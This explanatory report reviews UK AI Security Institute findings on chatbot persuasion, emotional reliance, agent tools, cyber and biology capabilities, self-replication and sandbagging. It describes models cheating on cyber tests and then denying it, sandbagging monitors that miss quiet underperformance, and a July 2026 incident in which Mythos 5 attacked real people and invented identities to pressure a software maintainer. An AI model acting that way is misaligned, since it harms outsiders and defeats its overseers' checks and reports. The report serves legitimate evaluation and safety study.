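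*Science* also published a commentary on this research, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), under a line warning of "an extensive threat of misinformation". AISI's results support a narrower concern, because most of the claims were accurate and the researchers measured opinions about policy, not whether people came to believe the false claims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises experiments like this one for not recording how often models use manipulative cues. A 10-point change in opinion could come from good arguments or from manipulation, and only manipulation is clearly harmful.

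Later experiments support the main finding but complicate the explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on two American policy questions with 19,145 people. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The researchers also reused AISI's fact-heavy prompt and found that it did not make the models more persuasive overall. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT models substantially less so, which means AISI's 27% gain does not apply to every model.

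A follow-up by AISI further supports the explanation that models persuade by supplying more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set newer models against elite debaters, including four world champions. The models won by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This fits the explanation, though shorter and slower replies differ from normal ones in other ways too.

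The loss of accuracy may already be less of a problem. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in AISI's experiments, and 95.7% of those claims passed the accuracy threshold. This suggests that a chatbot can be both persuasive and mostly truthful, though the result comes from a single model.

The *Science* study measured opinions, not actions such as voting. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind of action by asking people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach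 raised signing the least of eight strategies, though still by 16.2 points. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support a cause, but they increased signing mainly among people who already did.

These results make the concern about political influence more serious, because people acted on what a chatbot told them. They also make the 2025 study a less reliable guide to which techniques are most dangerous, since the best way to change someone's opinion may be a poor way to get them to act. Signing a petition takes little effort, and participants were again paid to take a survey, so nobody yet knows whether the same conversations would change votes.

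### Chatbots and voters' knowledge

Some voters already consult chatbots on their own initiative. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look up information relevant to their vote. The 13% may be a little high, since only 9% named chatbots when asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks.

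AISI's researchers then ran trials with 2,858 people to see whether this use left voters misinformed. Participants rated their belief in true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics, and then rated the statements again. In the first trial, some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral) and others a search engine. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, to almost exactly the same extent. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search engine users.

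This result need not contradict the persuasion study, because the two tested different things. Voters looking something up choose their own questions, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion study were told to win an argument. The studies also measured different outcomes, and someone can learn several true facts about immigration from a one-sided conversation while moving towards the side the chatbot favours. Finally, the voter study compared chatbot users with people using a search engine, who were also learning, while the control group in the persuasion study heard no argument.

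The second trial is harder to reconcile with the persuasion study. The researchers told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to be sycophantic, backing up whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a difference to people's beliefs compared with ordinary GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, which matched the user's existing view half the time, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. The persuasion study always measured movement towards the side the model was arguing for, so it would have picked up changes that this trial could miss.

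The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concluded that fears about elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That is reasonable for everyday questions to mainstream chatbots in 2024. But the trials covered short sessions in one country and did not include models with a reputation for strong political bias, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if someone deliberately built a misleading chatbot and persuaded voters to rely on it.

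### Emotional reliance on AI

AISI also surveyed 2,028 people, a sample designed to match the UK census, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Of all respondents, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The executive summary of the Trends Report rounds the 33% up to "over a third". A survey like this can't show whether such use helps or harms people. Someone who once asked a chatbot for advice after an argument would count towards the 33%, as would someone with few other people to talk to. The 4% who use AI this way every day are a better starting point for research on dependence, though daily use is not harmful in itself.

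The researchers looked for signs of distress in a Reddit community of more than two million users devoted to Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. During an outage on 10 June 2025, posting rose to more than 30 times its usual rate of about 33 posts an hour. Many posts were negative, and large numbers of users described anxiety, depression or restlessness. Some reported losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities.

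The outage worked as a natural experiment, because the app failed for everyone at once and users did not choose when to stop. The posts are good evidence that some people missed the app badly. But users of any popular service complain when it breaks, and AISI did not compare the surge with the reaction to outages of other services, such as a game or a music app. People who post in a forum about AI companions during an outage are also likely to be unusually attached to them. So the analysis cannot show how many users are dependent, or whether the app made them dependent. AISI had run large randomised trials on the effects of human-AI interaction, which are better suited to establishing cause, but the Trends Report does not include their results.

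### AI agents with access to money

AISI examined what AI agents can do in finance to look for risks. An agent carries out tasks in several steps and needs software tools to do anything outside its own conversation. Developers often supply these tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. One server might let an agent read share prices, while another might let it trade or send cryptocurrency.

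AISI's researchers took over 1,000 finance servers from 27,899 public listings and used a language model, with human review, to sort them into five levels of autonomy. The share of new servers that let agents carry out transactions, rather than only read and analyse data, grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the last month. AISI described this as agents being "increasingly entrusted with high-stakes activities". The listings are weaker evidence than that description suggests, because they show that developers had published the tools, but not that anyone had used them or that they worked as described.

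*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) extended the work to 177,436 tools of all kinds and added download figures for some of them. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let an agent change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% to 65% of use, as measured by downloads. This confirms that the shift towards action went well beyond finance. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so finance was only a small part of overall use. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

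Downloads indicate actual use better than listings do, but Stein could not see whether an agent ever called a downloaded tool. A tool's presence also doesn't mean that it caused any loss. Many financial agents could set off a bank run by withdrawing money at the same moment, but Stein described such system-wide risks as mostly theoretical so far.

The method is more useful as an early warning. An unofficial tool connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein tracked transaction tools as part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. The authorities could use this tracking to spot a new kind of payment tool before it spreads, but they would need records from banks or the companies running the agents to find out whether customers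 had lost money.

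## What did the Frontier AI Trends Report measure, and how have its findings held up?

AISI had mostly kept its test results within government and the AI companies until it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. The report draws on tests AISI had run since November 2023 on more than 30 models, but does not name the models or their developers. Most of its charts plot the best score any model had achieved by a given date, so the lines never fall, and they show little about how a typical model performed.

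The capability results come mainly from four kinds of test:

- **Question sets:** models answer questions or solve short problems, and software grades the results.
- **Long written tasks:** models write something complex, such as instructions for a laboratory experiment.
- **Agent tasks:** models use software tools over many steps, for example to attack a simulated computer network.
- **Trials with people:** researchers compare people who have an AI model's help with people who have only the internet.

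AISI ran most tasks ten times on each model and averaged the results. The report also covered safeguards, persuasion, emotional use of AI and agents in finance.

### What outsiders could and could not check

AISI said it wanted to show trends, not rank companies. But because the models are anonymous, readers cannot compare its scores with other tests of the same models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* pointed out that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations, although it had tested 22 anonymised models. AISI also withheld sensitive details, as it had in its research agenda, so outsiders cannot judge how closely its high-risk tasks resemble real attacks or laboratory work.

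AISI thought its scores probably understated the best models' abilities, because it often could not train the models further, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build custom tools for them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound, because a success proves that a model can do at least that much. But it is often unclear whether the ability will carry over to a different setting. A model could therefore be more capable than its score suggests but less dangerous in practice, because real targets are harder than test ones.

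AISI planned to publish regular editions, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the list of its posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no second edition. AISI instead released newer results in separate studies and usually named the models, which partly answers the complaint about anonymity.

### Cyber and software tasks

In late 2023 the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By the time of the Trends Report the figure was 50%. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

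AISI's summary defines an "apprentice" as someone with less than one year of experience, while its glossary says one to three years and at least a university-level knowledge of security. The scores are the same under either definition, but a model that can do half the work of someone three years into a career is more useful to a criminal than one that can do half a beginner's work.

AISI also measured how long a task models could complete without help. It estimated how long each task would take a human expert, then found the length at which a model would succeed half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow about 13-fold over those 30 months, for example from five minutes to just over an hour. AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth may have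 been faster.

AISI reported a similar rise in software engineering, where models' success rate on tasks that would take a person more than an hour went from below 5% in late 2023 to 42% in mid-2025. But long cyberattacks were still difficult for them. In one simulated network, models had to find a series of hidden pieces of text, each at a later stage of an attack. They increasingly found the easiest of the first three but rarely found the other two.

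The Trends Report's estimate of an eight-month doubling time was soon out of date. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, put the doubling time at 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with a little under threefold at the earlier rate. Some of the difference may come from the choice of dates, because the Trends Report's chart begins in early 2023. But the new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

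Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could no longer measure how long a task had to be before these models started to fail.

The 2026 results also made the finding that models struggle with long attacks out of date. "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulations, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three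 of ten attempts.

These simulations are easier than most real attacks. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. The results show that models can now plan and carry out a long attack, but not that they could do so against a well-defended company.

### The effect of larger computing budgets

A model's measured capability also depends on how much computing the testers allow it. Models process text in small units called tokens, and AISI limited them to 2.5 million per task when measuring task length so that it could compare models from different years. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a length for them. In the attack simulations, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

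In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the token limit changed a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. This confirms the Trends Report's warning about underestimation. It also makes the growth rates less certain, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit may hide some of the progress.

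### How far behind are open-weight models?

The Trends Report put the best freely available models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure came from a general index of AI ability and the eight-month figure from METR's tests of task length, so neither was specific to cyber-attacks.

AISI published that comparison in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On the longer simulations, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months before it. In internal tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

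This supports the Trends Report's finding that the gap had narrowed, but it also means open-weight models were probably further behind on cyber in 2025 than the general figure suggested. The gap gives defenders a few months to prepare before others can use similar abilities without safeguards, and often more cheaply. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for either Claude model. AISI did not predict whether open-weight developers would match the sudden advance of Mythos Preview as quickly.

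### Biology and chemistry

AISI wrote more than 280 open questions in each of biology and chemistry and tested them on people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reported that models now beat experts by up to 60%, meaning 60% of the experts' score. In biology, that is about 61% of the available marks (0.38 × 1.6), or 23 percentage points above the experts.

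For the long written tasks, models wrote protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Other language models graded these from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant something essential was missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI checked some of them in a laboratory.

AISI then tested whether this ability helped people without scientific training. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, if AISI used the usual convention). If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, the figure for the AI group would be about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high rather than 4.7.

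A later trial suggests that such help may not carry over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

Both results can be right. Someone following a complete written protocol can still contaminate a sample, misjudge a measurement or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong. If those mistakes are what usually stop novices, better instructions will change little. A trial of 153 people could also be too small to detect a modest benefit, so the result does not show that AI gives no help.

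AISI had its own evidence that the benefits extend to the laboratory. Models scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. In internal studies, novices with AI help succeeded at some hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the more determined novices may have asked more questions, and AISI did not report how a group without AI had done. Hong and colleagues' randomised trial is better evidence of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. The Trends Report's findings on knowledge and writing still hold, but they are weak evidence of how many more people could carry out dangerous work.

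### Self-replication and deliberate underperformance

The Trends Report also covered abilities that could help an AI system escape human control, including self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. AISI tested this with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering four stages: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the model running. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model's success rate was under 5% in early 2023, but two models exceeded 60% in summer 2025.

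The tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do in reality, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying cloud computing time. In a real attempt, the model would also have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. In practice, models did worse at the later stages than the earlier ones, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

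The other ability is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models could do this when researchers told them to. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests to find out whether any did it unprompted. The monitor checked the models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, for signs of sandbagging. It found no model stating an intention to underperform, though a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

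The search is good evidence that models weren't openly planning to fail, but much weaker evidence that none was sandbagging, because it could easily have missed a model that underperformed without writing down its intention. AISI's experiments had shown that such monitors become less accurate as tasks get harder, partly because a deliberate failure looks like an honest mistake. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one.

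It would be even weaker for newer models. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

RepliBench measures what a model can do if asked, while alignment tests examine what it tends to do. In November 2025 AISI published lessons from alignment tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. By April 2026 it was testing whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research.

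### Cheating on the tests

In July 2026 AISI reported that models also broke the rules of its cyber tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the task to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system that was not part of the test. All five models it examined cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*.

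Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading their chains of thought did not reveal every case. Cheating could make a model look more capable than it is, whereas the errors AISI had warned about in the Trends Report would make it look less capable. AISI said that people had checked the runs behind its published scores to make sure cheating had not affected them, as 茄子 also reported.

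### The incident of July 2026

A week later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a cyber test 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs a model had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

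To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the companies' protections against cyber misuse. The models had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had not told them what they were forbidden to do online, and mistakes in the set-up made some tasks seem impossible to solve as intended. These conditions differ from ordinary use, so the share of runs that went wrong is not an estimate of how often a public product would behave this way. Mythos 5 had a high share, nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

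It is hard to believe that this incident was a stunt to show off developers' powerful new tools, though the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered this about incidents like it. AISI does not sell AI models, the report exposed failings in AISI's own security, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that the activity had broken its rules.

AISI's researchers then tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually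 answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25 attempts.

A simple mistake cannot explain this pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected motivated reasoning, in which a model uses bad arguments to justify continuing its task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI system because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

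The incident involved neither sandbagging nor self-replication, so it does not contradict the Trends Report's statement that AISI had seen no model attempt either unprompted. But it makes that statement much less reassuring. In 2025 AISI was mostly tracking abilities a dangerous model would need, and less than a year later it had observed a model deceiving real people without being told to.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October it had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.
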